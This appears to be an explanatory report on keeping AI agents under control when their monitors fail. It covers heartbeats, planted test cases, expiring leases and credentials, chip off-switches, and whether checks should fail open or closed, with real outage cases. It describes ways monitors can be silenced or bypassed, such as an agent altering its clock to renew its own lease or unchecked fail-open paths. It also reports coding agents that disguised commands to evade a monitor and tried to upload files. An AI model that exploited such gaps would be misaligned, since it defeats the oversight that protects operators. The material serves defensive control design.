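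When heartbeats stop, the server can send one query to the agent, if the agent allows it. An answer doesn't cancel the "unreachable" mark, but it suggests that the reporting has failed rather than the agent. The draft treats AI monitors as agents with their own heartbeats, so the same rules apply to them. If a monitor becomes unreachable or stalled, the draft recommends treating the gap in coverage as an incident, for example by restricting the agents the monitor was watching.

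*HearthNet* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler rule for AI agents that run a smart home. A coordinating agent marks another agent unresponsive if its heartbeat is missing for two consecutive intervals. The paper gives a default of 60 seconds but doesn't specify whether this covers one interval or both. An agent that acts every 5 seconds could take 12 actions in one minute or 24 in two. That delay is acceptable for an agent that adjusts lights and speakers but long for one with access to a production database.

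HearthNet's coordinator may also learn of a crash before the timeout ends, because the program that relays messages sends a notice when an agent disconnects unexpectedly. HearthNet has no equivalent of "stalled", and it is designed for agents that may crash but don't deceive. Zhan and colleagues tested it in a single home setup with four agents and about ten devices. Gosmar and colleagues list trials with independent users as future work, so neither rule yet has evidence from a system as large as the example company.

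### Combining several channels

A company can reduce both kinds of error by checking the monitor in more than one way. For example, the gateway could receive heartbeats over the main network, poll the monitor over a separate network and look in a database for its latest verdicts. Suppose each channel wrongly reports a loss in 1% of checks on a working monitor and misses 5% of real losses. If the channels fail independently, the results depend on how many must report a loss before the system acts:

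| Rule | False losses | Missed losses |
|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 1% | 5% |
| Either of two | 1.99% | 0.25% |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 9.75% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.73% |

Acting when either of two channels indicates a loss misses few real losses but nearly doubles the false alarms, so it suits a response that is easy to undo, such as a short pause. Requiring both channels to agree almost eliminates false alarms but misses nearly a tenth of real losses. Requiring two of three channels to agree produces fewer false alarms and fewer missed losses than a single channel, but it means building and maintaining two more channels.

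The system also needs a rule for a channel that is out of service. If one of the three is down for repairs and the system counts it as reporting a loss, either of the other two can trigger the response, and the false-loss rate rises from 0.03% to 1.99%. If the system counts the missing channel as reporting no loss, both of the others must report a loss to trigger the response, and the system misses 9.75% of real losses. The system should therefore alert an engineer when a single channel fails, even though it can keep running on the other two.

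These figures also hold only if the channels fail independently. A common-cause failure is a single fault that disables several parts believed to be independent. In 1961, for example, a fault at one relay station cut several US military warning lines. If a tenth of each channel's errors affect all three channels at once, false losses under the two-of-three rule rise from 0.03% to about 0.12%, and missed losses rise from 0.73% to about 1.1%. Giving the existing channels separate power supplies, networks and software helps more than adding a fourth or fifth channel, which wouldn't remove these shared errors.

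### A live signal from an unconscious driver

At Waterfall, the weight of the unconscious driver's legs probably held the dead-man pedal in position. The pedal worked rather like a windowed watchdog, because it accepted only pressure within a certain range.

That range was wider than it first appeared. According to the NSW Ministry of Transport, investigators measured the pedals of several Tangara trains and found that a driver needed about 84 to 96 newtons to engage one. Once engaged, the pedal stayed down until the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons. The specification set no minimum for this release force. In the simulator, a volunteer of the driver's build could hold the pedal with one foot while sitting with legs crossed.

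Routine tests didn't reveal the problem. Every 90 days, maintenance staff pressed the pedal until an indicator light came on. This showed that the pedal could register a driver, but not whether an unconscious driver would release it. Checking only that a monitor's heartbeat arrives has the same weakness. Engineers also need to freeze the part of the monitor that reviews actions and see whether the heartbeat stops.

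The train had a second channel, a guard at the rear who could apply the emergency brakes. The guard realised something was wrong only when the train failed to brake at the usual place, and by then it was too late. The railway hadn't trained its guards to recognise a speeding train, and some were reluctant to challenge a driver.

An alerter, the railway version of a challenge-response check, would have had to act quickly to prevent the crash. The train overturned about 70 seconds after the driver applied full power, which was probably the driver's last action. Only devices that tracked both the driver's actions and the train's speed could complete their warning cycle in under 60 seconds. They also add to the driver's workload, and in another rail investigation the ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, warned that they might be less effective on a busy city railway.

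An AI monitoring system needs a timeout shorter than the time an agent takes to do serious harm. If an agent can delete a database with a single command, no timeout is short enough, so the gateway has to hold that command until the monitor approves it.

### Making the heartbeat depend on the work

The simplest improvement is to include evidence of work in the heartbeat. The example company's monitor could report how many actions it has reviewed, and the gateway could compare that with how many it has sent. At 40 actions a second, the count should rise by about 400 with each heartbeat. If it rises by only 250, the monitor is falling behind by 150 actions every 10 seconds. After five minutes at that rate, 4,500 actions would be waiting for review, and an ordinary heartbeat would not reveal the backlog.

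A count of reviews doesn't show whether they are any good. A monitor that approves everything after a faulty update can still report 400 reviews every 10 seconds. Gosmar and colleagues also acknowledge that a compromised agent can send correctly formatted heartbeats indefinitely, and an outside attacker may be able to forge them.

The company can test the reviewing itself with planted test cases, which are fake actions that the monitor ought to flag. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. For an AI monitor, the test could work as follows:

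1. A separate test program chooses a harmful action, such as sending customer records to an unknown server, and adds it to the queue of real actions.
2. The monitor reviews it in the same way as any other action, with nothing to mark it as a test.
3. The test program checks whether the monitor objects within, say, 20 seconds.
4. The gateway recognises the fake action by an identifier that the monitor can't see, and discards it whatever the verdict.

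The gateway then treats the monitor as working only if its heartbeats arrive and it keeps passing these tests. One planted case a minute would add very little to the 2,400 real actions the monitor reviews in that time. If the monitor started approving everything, the gateway would usually detect this within a minute or two.

A good monitor sometimes misses a planted case, so the company again has to decide how many misses to allow. Suppose the monitor normally catches 95% of planted cases and gets one a minute. It will then miss two in a row about 3.4 times a day and three in a row about once every six days. Waiting for three misses prevents most false trips, but detecting a monitor that has stopped flagging anything then takes two to three minutes, plus the time allowed for an answer. The heartbeat is still useful because it detects a plain crash within 30 seconds.

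Planted cases can also reveal a partial decline in a monitor's catch rate, which a heartbeat can't show. A monitor that catches 95% of planted cases misses about five in every 100. If a software update reduces its catch rate to 70%, it misses about 30, and an engineer could see the difference in less than two hours of results.

The test program should plant some harmless actions too, because otherwise a broken monitor that flags everything would pass. It should also vary the harmful ones. If it uses the same command every time, the monitor may recognise that command, or return a stored answer, while missing new kinds of attack. Even varied tests cover only the kinds of harm someone thought to include, so engineers should add cases whenever a real incident gets past the monitor.

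## Permission that expires unless it is renewed

Detecting that a monitor has failed doesn't stop the agents it was watching. In many designs, the program that detects the failure must then send a stop command, which has to reach every agent. If a broken network cut off the monitor's signals, it may block the command too.

Another kind of dead-man switch gives the agent permission to act for only a short time, such as a minute, and the permission ends unless somebody renews it. Computer scientists call this a lease. It needs no stop command. If the network fails, renewals stop arriving and the permission runs out. The machines in the heartbeat example, which paused their own agents after several missed heartbeats, already used a simple lease, since each heartbeat extended the agent's permission by a few seconds. Under the Agent Status Protocol, by contrast, the server only marks a silent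 agent "unreachable", and something else has to stop it.

A lease depends on a clock that the agent can't change and a program outside the agent that blocks its actions when the lease expires.

### Leases on files

Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, used expiring permissions to keep copies of files up to date. Workstations fetched files from a central server and kept copies in memory, which saved time but meant that a workstation might use an old copy after somebody had changed the original. In Gray and Cheriton's design, the server grants a lease with each copy, lasting, for example, 10 seconds. Until the lease ends, nobody can change the file without the workstation's approval. If the workstation has crashed or lost its connection, the server waits for the lease to run out and then makes the change.

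The Andrew file system relied on notifications instead. When a file changed, the server notified the workstations that held copies. If a notification couldn't get through, the change went ahead anyway, and a workstation could keep using its old copy until its next routine check, up to ten minutes later. Similarly, an AI agent that misses a stop command could keep running, but it may have no routine check to catch the error.

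Short leases added little server traffic in Gray and Cheriton's model. A 10-second lease on an unshared file cut the traffic for keeping copies current to a tenth of what it was when workstations checked every time, and total server traffic was 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired. These figures come from a recording of one workstation's activity, and Gray and Cheriton acknowledged that they had little experience of leases in daily use. Later storage systems adopted leases widely, partly because leases keep working when a network splits in two.

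Leases also simplify recovery from a crash. The server only has to store the longest term it has granted, not a list of every lease. After restarting, it waits that long before changing any files. A company that issues 60-second leases to its AI agents can wait just over a minute after a server crash and then safely give their tasks to new agents.

### Which clock errors are dangerous

Gray and Cheriton identified two dangerous clock errors in leases, a server clock that runs too fast and a holder's clock that runs too slow. With either error, the server may treat the lease as over while the holder is still using it. The opposite errors only make the holder stop early or renew more often than necessary.

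The two clocks don't have to show the same time of day. The server can grant "60 seconds" rather than "until 1:21 a.m.", and the lease then works as long as the clocks' drift has a known limit. To be safe, the holder has to use a shorter term than the server granted:

usable term = granted term − time to deliver the lease − allowance for clock error

If the result is zero or less, the lease is useless, because it has expired by the time it arrives.

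### A 60-second lease

Suppose the example company gives each of its 200 agents a 60-second lease, and a program on the agent's machine enforces it. When a lease ends, the server may give the task to a replacement agent, so the old agent must have stopped by then. Each clock may run up to 1% fast or slow.

In the worst case, the server's clock runs 1% fast and the clock on the agent's machine runs 1% slow. The server's clock then reaches 60 seconds after 59.4 real seconds, when the machine's clock shows 58.8. The machine therefore has to stop the agent when its own clock reaches 58.8 seconds. It should start counting when it sends the renewal request, because the server starts its count after that, and counting from the reply could let the agent run too long.

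With a renewal every 20 seconds, it might seem that an agent could survive two failures in a row. But the third attempt would come at 60 seconds, 1.2 seconds after the agent had stopped, so it can survive only one. Renewing every 19 seconds moves the third attempt to 57 seconds, which leaves 1.8 seconds for the reply. If 1% of renewals fail, independently of one another, that one second makes a large difference:

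| Renewal interval | Failures in a row an agent survives | False trips across 200 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1 | 85 a day |
| 19 seconds | 2 | 0.9 a day |
| 14 seconds | 3 | 4 a year |

Failures that come in bursts would raise all three figures, as they did with heartbeats. A machine can also retry every few seconds after a failure instead of waiting for the next scheduled renewal.

After its last renewal, an agent that acts every 5 seconds can take up to 12 more actions, or 2,400 across the company. A 30-second lease renewed every 9 seconds would halve these numbers and still tolerate two failed renewals. The 1.2-second clock margin matters mainly when another agent may take over the task. If the lease is only meant to limit unwatched work, an extra second allows at most one more action per agent.

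### Keeping the agent from renewing its own lease

An agent that can change its machine's clock can extend its own lease. The machine should therefore time the lease with a counter of elapsed time, which isn't affected by changes to the date. The agent's account also shouldn't have access to the program that enforces the lease. A time limit in the agent's instructions is no substitute, because only the agent would apply it.

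The tool gateway is a better place to check the lease, because every command has to pass through it. A machine might confirm that its lease is valid, freeze for 30 seconds and then send a command after the lease has expired. The gateway would refuse that command because it checks the lease when the command arrives.

The company also has to decide when to renew a lease. If the server renews every lease automatically, the agents stop when the network fails but keep running when the monitor fails. The server could instead renew a lease only after the monitor confirms that it has reviewed the agent's latest actions. If the monitor crashes, the confirmations stop and the leases run out, even if nobody has noticed. A faulty monitor that approves everything would still get the leases renewed, so the company would also need the planted test cases.

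### Short-lived credentials and task scopes

Companies can apply the same idea to the passwords and access tokens that agents use. The issuer digitally signs a short-lived credential's expiry time so that the agent can't alter it, and each tool can check the signature and the time without contacting the issuer. To cancel a long-lived credential early, the company has to tell every tool that accepts it, and any tool that misses the message will keep accepting the credential. A five-minute credential stops working everywhere within five minutes, even if somebody has stolen it. The company still has to close any database connections that are open when the credential expires.

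A task scope limits what an agent can do with a credential. In the database migration, the agent could have permission to read the old table and write to the new one until 2:00 a.m., but not to delete anything. Deletion could require a separate permission that a person grants for ten minutes.

Suppose every permission in the migration, including the one for the scheduled deletion, depends on a 60-second lease that only a working monitor can renew. The monitor stops responding at 1:20, and by about 1:21 the agent can no longer copy records. When the scheduled job tries to delete the old table at 2:00, its permission has expired, so the database rejects the request. The 3.6 million uncopied records survive even though nobody remembered to cancel the job.

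An expiring permission can also cause harm if it runs out partway through a task. If the agent's lease ended during the two-minute switch to the new table, the website would stay closed to new orders. The gateway could block the switch unless the agent has a lease long enough to finish it, perhaps three minutes. A lease that long allows up to 36 unwatched actions, so it should cover only the commands needed for the switch.

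### Chips that need a licence to compute

Some researchers want to build expiring permissions into AI chips, so that a chip stops working if its owner can't get a new licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares these licences to temporary passwords that each unlock a set amount of computing. One purpose is to make stolen or smuggled chips useless. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a broader "pause button" that would let governments halt large AI projects by refusing renewals.

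Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, chose a dead-man switch because there is no reliable way to send a stop signal to a chip that is offline, shielded and in an unknown place. The design adds thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, to each chip. Each controls a simple operation that the chip needs, such as addition or routing data, and works as follows:

1. When the chip is switched on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
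2. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, the block stops its part of the chip.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. The block contains only a public key, which can check a signature but can't create one, so an attacker who opens the chip finds no secret that would help forge a licence.

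Because the allowance is a number of operations, the block doesn't need a trusted clock. But a licence meant to last one day at full speed would last ten days at a tenth of that speed. Switching the chip off resets the allowance to zero, so thieves who unplug a chip need a new licence to use it.

Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the operations they control. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers the estimate tight, because defences against electrical attacks need extra circuitry. But even at four times the size, the blocks would occupy only about 2% of the chip, so finding space for them is an easier problem than getting chipmakers to include them.

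### What exists and what is only proposed

Ansari assessed 20 ways to govern AI through hardware and classed embedded off-switches as technically plausible but without working prototypes. Leading chipmakers would need an estimated 18 months to four years to develop this kind of enforcement, and it would take another four years to become widespread. Even if work had begun when the assessment appeared in April 2026, it would not be widespread until late 2031 at the earliest.

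Some of the parts already exist. The H100 checks that its firmware (built-in software) carries a valid signature, and it has counters that track the operations it performs. Ansari also describes a RAND proposal for chips that drop to 1% of normal performance when a licence expires. RAND compared it to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that locks some processor features until the customer has a licence. Intel On Demand shows that a chipmaker can sell hardware with locked features, but smugglers would have a much stronger motive than Intel's customers to break the lock.

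US lawmakers have proposed two related bills, but neither requires expiring licences. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). James (2026), in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, reports that the bill covers models costing at least $100 million to train and allows fines of up to $20 million a day. A person would still have to order the stop.

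The Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025, is meant to find smuggled chips. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would require exported AI chips to have a security mechanism that can verify whether they have been illegally diverted. If the mechanism can't verify this, the bill calls for a report to the Commerce Department, so the default is an alert and the chip keeps running. In mid-November, lawmakers were still negotiating the act as part of the annual defence bill.

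The most demanding option in the bill would have chips signal their location. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". However, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Representative Bill Foster, Nvidia staff told him the company could meet them. Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm this. Being able to report its location doesn't give a chip an off switch, but a licensing system could use the location to decide whether to renew the chip's license.

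### The debate over chip licences

The main argument for expiring licences is that they can disable a chip without anyone having to find it or catch its user doing something wrong. A smuggled chip stops working when its licence expires because its new owner can't get another. The argument is weaker for a chip in a legitimate data centre, because the authoriser needs evidence of a problem to refuse a known customer. If an AI system there misbehaves and nobody notices, the authoriser will keep renewing the licence.

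One objection is that a failure of the licence server could stop every user's chips. In one of Petrie's calculations, a million chips with 1,000 blocks each need two licences per block per day, or 2 billion in total. An attacker who destroyed every copy of the signing keys would disable the chips permanently. Petrie proposes storing backup keys in several places, making licences last for days, and adding other delivery methods, such as satellite links or hand-carried storage devices. These measures would get most users through a short outage. But each backup key is another copy that could be stolen, and a thief could use it to issue unlimited licences.

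Whoever holds the keys would also gain great power. Ansari considers remote disablement politically speculative because many countries would refuse to depend on a foreign government's approval. Ansari also warns that authoritarian governments could abuse central control over computing. Even an order to a single company can affect users worldwide, as happened in June 2026, when the US government told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its AI models. According to Perez, the company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, and worldwide access did not return until 1 July.

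Supporters suggest requiring several governments to approve each licence. This makes abuse harder, but if approval has to be unanimous, any one government can halt the chips by not answering. Suppose five governments are each independently available 99% of the time. All five are available at once only about 95% of the time, while at least three are available about 99.999% of the time. A majority rule is therefore much safer against outages, although it would let three governments cut off the other two. Ansari lists how to handle an unresponsive government among the open questions and notes that no prototype exists.

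Chips already in use don't have security blocks, and replacing them takes years, so an AI model copied to older chips could keep running there. As a partial solution, Petrie's earlier *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes new firmware that could let existing chips with certain common security features, probably including the H100, support licences within about a year. This would be much faster to introduce than security blocks but easier to defeat. According to Ansari, the H100's security features don't protect the chip itself from physical attack.

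Hospitals and other critical services need a grace period, because a missed renewal shouldn't shut them down immediately. But a longer grace period gives a dangerous system more time to act. With a three-day licence, an agent that acts every 5 seconds could take about 51,800 actions after the last renewal, compared with 12 under a 60-second lease. Slowing the chip to 1% of its speed instead of stopping it wouldn't help a hospital much, since a reply that normally takes two seconds would take more than three minutes.

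An operator can avoid some of this conflict by giving chip licences longer terms than agent leases. A chip licence that lasts for days makes a stolen chip useless before long, but leaves time to repair a licence server. Inside the data centre, each agent can have a 60-second lease from the operator's own server. If that server fails, the agents stop within a minute, but the chips can keep running the hospital's other software.

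## Halting or continuing when a check does not answer

A lease stops an agent whenever its renewal fails to arrive, even if the only fault is a restarting server. Most silences are probably harmless in this way, so a company has to decide whether stopping is worth the cost. It can do so in advance with three estimates:

- q is the probability that a silent check hides real danger, for example because an attacker has disabled the monitor.
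- L is the loss if the danger is real and the agents keep running unwatched.
- S is the cost of stopping, including lost work and delays for customers.

Halting costs S whether or not there is any danger. Continuing costs L if the danger is real and nothing otherwise, so its average cost is q × L. Halting is cheaper when q × L is greater than S, which gives the rule:

halt when q > S/L

### The rule with numbers

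Suppose the example company's monitor goes silent 51 times a year. Fifty of these outages are harmless and one hides an attack, so q is 1/51, or about 2%. Each halt of the 200 agents costs $2,000.

If unwatched agents could do $500,000 of damage, the threshold is $2,000/$500,000, or 0.4%. The company should halt, because 2% is well above that. Halting every time costs $102,000 a year, while continuing every time costs $500,000. If the agents work only on test copies and could do at most $20,000 of damage, the threshold rises to 10% and the company should let them continue. Continuing would then cost $20,000 a year, compared with $102,000 for halting.

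The rule assumes that halting prevents the whole loss. If half the damage happens before the timeout expires, L should include only the other half, and the 0.4% threshold becomes 0.8%. The rule also treats one loss of $500,000 as no worse than 250 halts at $2,000 each. If a $500,000 loss would bankrupt a company, it should halt at a lower q.

A company that lets its agents continue should log every action so that the monitor can review them once it recovers. If the agents take 40 actions a second, a ten-minute outage leaves 24,000 to review. A monitor that can review 50 actions a second would need 40 minutes to catch up, because new actions keep arriving and leave it capacity for only 10 old ones a second.

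### Estimating the danger

Most companies will have no confirmed hostile outage on record, but even after 50 outages, all harmless, q could still be nearly 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that q is below 0.4% would take about 750 harmless outages in a row, or 15 years at the example company's rate. A clean record is therefore a poor reason to leave agents running when they could do $500,000 of damage.

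The length of an outage is also evidence of whether it is hostile. Suppose 45 of the 50 harmless outages end within two minutes because the monitor restarts itself, while the one hostile outage lasts longer. After two minutes, only five harmless outages and the hostile one remain, so q rises from 2% to about 17%. This is above the 10% threshold for the agents on test copies, so the company could let those agents continue for two minutes and then halt them, if a longer halt costs less than about $3,300.

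These estimates come from past outages. They would be too low if attackers learned that silencing the monitor lets actions through.

### A default for each action

The $2,000 and the $500,000 cover everything the agents do, but most of the cost of stopping comes from routine work and most of the possible damage from a few risky commands. The company could divide both figures by type of action:

| Type of action | Cost of blocking it (S) | Possible loss (L) | Threshold (S/L) | Default when q is 2% |
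|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing files in the agent's own folder | $1,200 | $500 | 240% | Continue |
| Calling internal test services | $400 | $9,500 | 4.2% | Continue |
| Installing software from the internet | $300 | $90,000 | 0.33% | Block |
| Changing production systems | $100 | $400,000 | 0.025% | Block |

Stopping file edits costs more than the worst damage they can do, so no value of q would justify stopping them. Blocking only software installation and production changes costs $400 per outage. The company also accepts a 2% chance of losing up to $10,000, which adds about $200 on average. The total is about $600, compared with $2,000 for halting everything and $9,800 for letting everything continue.

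The table lists the four kinds of loss separately, but one can lead to another. An agent could write harmful code in its own folder during an outage and deploy it afterwards, so the check on deployments has to examine the code as well as the command.

Engineers may find it easier to rank actions by severity before estimating their monetary cost. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a 0-to-10 scale the company used to grade harmful actions by its coding agent. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

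### What four products do

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sets its defaults by type of action. In its auto mode, a separate AI model called the classifier reviews actions in place of a person. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, reading files and editing files in the project folder generally skip the classifier. The classifier must approve most other actions, such as shell commands and network requests, as well as edits to a few protected files, including Claude Code's own configuration.

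According to Anthropic, the action doesn't run if the classifier is down, times out or returns an answer the software can't read. The agent receives an error message and usually tries again. Anthropic's *Error reference*, an earlier version of the same guide from May 2026, adds that reads, searches and edits in the project folder keep working. A classifier outage therefore blocks the riskier actions but still lets the agent investigate and write code.

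Auto mode handles several other failures in their own ways:

- When Anthropic's servers do the reviewing, ten responses in a row without a verdict end the agent's turn. Earlier versions refused each action but never stopped the agent from trying.
- If a conversation is too long for the classifier to read, Claude Code asks the user to approve the action. In an unattended run there is nobody to ask, so the action doesn't run, though the rest of the task can continue.
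- If another program changes a command after the classifier has approved it, Claude Code refuses the command because the approval covered a different one.
- When a sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews its full history. If a separate safety filter refuses that review, Claude Code still delivers the sub-agent's results, with a warning to treat them as untrusted.

The final review of a sub-agent is the only one of these checks that fails open. The risk is limited because the sub-agent's individual actions have already been through the usual checks.

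Microsoft's content filter for AI models, which checks prompts and replies for material such as violence and hate speech, fails open. As of November 2025, according to Microsoft, if the filter was down or too slow, the request went through unfiltered. The reply arrived with status code 200, the standard code for success, and only an error message inside it showed that the filter hadn't run. A program that checks only the status code would treat the reply as filtered. Developers can make their own applications fail closed by checking for the error and discarding any reply that contains it.

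Failing open is easier to defend for a chatbot than for an agent. An unfiltered chatbot reply may offend or mislead the person who reads it, but that person can still ignore it. If a program runs an agent's output as a command, nobody has the chance to read and reject it first.

Cisco's DefenseClaw, which checks the actions of coding agents, has three settings for failure. Cisco's *Fail modes* explains them:

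- One covers a checking service that answers with nonsense, such as a garbled message or one with no decision in it. By default the action goes ahead with a warning.
- Another covers a service that the agent can't reach at all. Again, the action goes ahead by default.
- The third overrides the setting for nonsense answers in a single terminal session.

Cisco argues that disabling a developer's tool because the checking service is restarting is worse than a brief gap in coverage. Under the rule, this assumes that q is small and that a developer's laptop can't do much damage. Cisco recommends failing closed in both cases only for regulated systems that serve several customers, and it advises their operators to page someone as soon as the service goes down. Its "strict" recommendation for a production system with one customer still lets actions through when the service is unreachable. Under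 the rule, that is a poor choice for an agent that can delete production data.

DefenseClaw also has an older setting that looks like a fourth control. Its default value is "closed", but the scripts that check an agent's actions never read it. An operator who sees that value could easily believe the system fails closed when it actually fails open.

The AISIX gateway, which passes requests between applications and AI models, used to let requests through by default when a remote check failed. According to *Guardrail Behavior*, part of its documentation, version 0.11.0 changed the default to blocking them. Operators can still choose to fail open, and the gateway then usually records why a request went through unchecked.

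### Failing open by accident

A system can also fail open by accident. Programmers often wrap a call to another service in code that catches errors, so that one failure doesn't crash the whole program. If the call to the safety check fails and that code just logs the error and continues, the agent's command runs unchecked.

Whether a command runs when the monitor does not answer also depends on how the gateway's condition is written. A gateway that refuses a command only if the verdict is "block" will run it when there is no verdict, while a gateway that runs a command only if the verdict is "allow" will refuse it. Both behave identically while the monitor works, so ordinary use doesn't reveal the difference. The second gateway follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of basing access on permission.

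A timeout can let actions through unreviewed even if the monitor hasn't crashed. Suppose the gateway waits two seconds for a verdict and then lets the action proceed. If 40 actions arrive each second and the monitor can review only 25, the other 15 go ahead without review.

Some data never reaches the check. AISIX doesn't apply its content checks, which it calls guardrails, to uploaded or downloaded files, even if an operator has set them to fail closed. The usage records for files don't show that the checks were skipped. An agent that couldn't send a customer's details in a chat message could upload them in a file. *Guardrail Behavior* advises operators to screen files before they reach the gateway.

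Coverage can also shrink when someone changes the configuration. AISIX lets operators combine models into a group. A guardrail attached to one of the models checks requests addressed to that model, but not those that reach it through the group. If someone deletes the only model a guardrail covers, the guardrail stops checking anything and the gateway logs a single warning.

An upgrade can have the same effect. Older versions of AISIX ignored the fail-open setting on keyword filters, so switching it on changed nothing. Newer versions apply it, so after an upgrade, a filter with the setting on starts letting through requests that the gateway can't read. Engineers can find many of these gaps by listing every route from an agent to its tools and noting which check covers each one.

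### Monitors that review actions afterwards

A monitor that reviews actions after they happen is fail-open by design, because agents act without waiting for its answer. OpenAI uses such a monitor on its own coding agents. In March 2026 the company reported that the monitor covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, used OpenAI's most capable model at the time, and sent the more serious cases to people within 30 minutes. It had caught agents disguising commands to get past monitors and trying to upload files to the public internet. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a faster monitor could eventually check actions before agents take them.

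An agent working at the example company's pace takes 360 actions in 30 minutes. A 30-minute delay is acceptable for a bad edit that somebody can reverse, but reviewing an upload afterwards can't make the file private again. The missing 0.1% also matters because it consisted mainly of custom and local setups, which may have fewer other safeguards.

Reviewing afterwards still has advantages. It doesn't slow the agents down, and the monitor can read the whole conversation, which may reveal a pattern that no single command would show. It also gives companies some evidence about how often their agents misbehave. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor reviewed tens of millions of records of agents' work over five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, many of them during deliberate tests, and no real conversation reached the highest alert level.

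If OpenAI reviewed 20 million conversations, there was about one moderate alert for every 20,000. With 200 conversations in progress at the example company, the chance that at least one would cause such an alert is about 1%. This is a rough estimate of how often trouble might coincide with an outage by chance. It may be too high because the alerts include the deliberate tests, or too low because the monitor may have missed some misbehaviour. It also leaves out anyone who silences the monitor on purpose.

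A company can limit the damage by capping how many actions an agent may take before the monitor reviews them. For example, the gateway could refuse an agent's next command once 60 of its actions are waiting for review. If the monitor crashes, each agent then stops after about five minutes. The few commands that could do serious harm in that time still need approval in advance.

### Outages at Google and Cloudflare

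The case for failing open comes mainly from large internet services, where broken checks have caused more disruption than the problems they were meant to prevent. On 12 June 2025, a fault in Google Cloud's Service Control disrupted services for more than seven hours. According to the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes, Service Control handles permissions, policies and usage quotas for every request to Google's programming interfaces.

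Google had added a new quota check two weeks earlier, but nothing had triggered the code. Then somebody entered a policy with blank fields, and the policy spread worldwide within seconds. Willison (2025), a software developer's blog, quotes Google's explanation that the code couldn't handle the blank fields, so Service Control crashed and kept crashing each time it restarted.

Google's incident report, reposted by its customer Ventrata, set out a plan to separate Service Control's functions and make them fail open, so that Service Control could keep serving requests when a check failed. Separation matters because the functions carry different risks. A quota check that fails open briefly lets some customers use more than their share, while a permission check that fails open may let strangers read private data. A company can treat the two checks differently only if a crash in one doesn't bring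 down the other.

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had two similar outages later that year. On 18 November, a database change roughly doubled the size of a file listing the traits that an AI model examines to distinguish bots from people. The file normally listed about 60 traits, but duplicates pushed it over the limit of 200 that the software reading it could accept. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the software crashed and websites returned errors until most traffic recovered about three hours later.

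For customers on an older version, the software instead kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, which in Cloudflare's system marks a likely bot. Websites that blocked bots therefore turned away many real people. The missing score looked dangerous, unlike the missing reading in the temperature example from industrial control, because the effect of a zero depends on how the next program interprets it.

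Cloudflare's outage of 5 December began with an attempt to protect customers from a newly discovered security flaw. Engineers switched off an internal testing tool that wasn't compatible with the fix, which exposed an old bug in the software that applies security rules. Cloudflare (2025) reports that for about 25 minutes the outage affected customers accounting for 28% of its web traffic. According to TechInformed, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and Anthropic's Claude.ai were among the services people couldn't reach.

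After its December 5, 2025 outage, Cloudflare blamed "incorrectly applied hard-fail logic" and promised to let traffic through when a configuration file was corrupt. It also planned to let customers choose between failing open and failing closed for some services. Surfing Complexity's blog post *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) treats this choice as a tradeoff between security and reliability. It describes the same tradeoff in installing an urgent security patch, since the patch can break the service.

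Under the policy Cloudflare had settled on by May 2026, if a new configuration is unusable, its systems first go back to the last one that worked, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If that isn't possible, each service fails open or closed depending on whether reduced protection is better than no service. The bot model now fails open.

Failing closed had also slowed the repairs. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), security systems in both incidents kept staff from reaching the tools they needed. Cloudflare later built backup access to 18 important services, and more than 200 people practised using it in April 2026. The example company's engineer likewise needs a way to restart the monitor without the monitor's approval.

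### How far the outages apply to AI agents

The rule explains why Cloudflare's bot model should fail open. If the model stops and traffic still gets through, websites receive more unwanted bots for a few hours, which is a small loss (L) for most of them. If its failure blocks all traffic, many businesses go offline, which is a larger harm (S). Because S is larger than L, halting would be wrong even if every outage let in some bots.

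For most coding agents, halting when a check does not answer is less harmful than continuing. A shop may lose a sale when its website won't load, but unfinished code can usually wait until morning. An unwatched agent may be able to delete data or publish secrets. Agents that run on the same model may also share a weakness, so a malicious instruction that fools one could fool many of the 200 at once.

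The lesson applies better to agents that keep a live service running. If an agent is repairing a hospital's booking system, blocking its commands can harm patients, just as Cloudflare's errors harmed its customers. Even then, the company could let the agent restart servers without review but block it from deleting records.

None of the three outages was an attack, which supports a low estimate of q. But engineers may not be able to tell this during an outage. In November, Cloudflare's staff first suspected a large attack, partly because the company's separately hosted status page happened to fail at the same time. An engineer in the middle of an incident could easily estimate q far too high or too low, which is a good reason to choose the default beforehand from past records.

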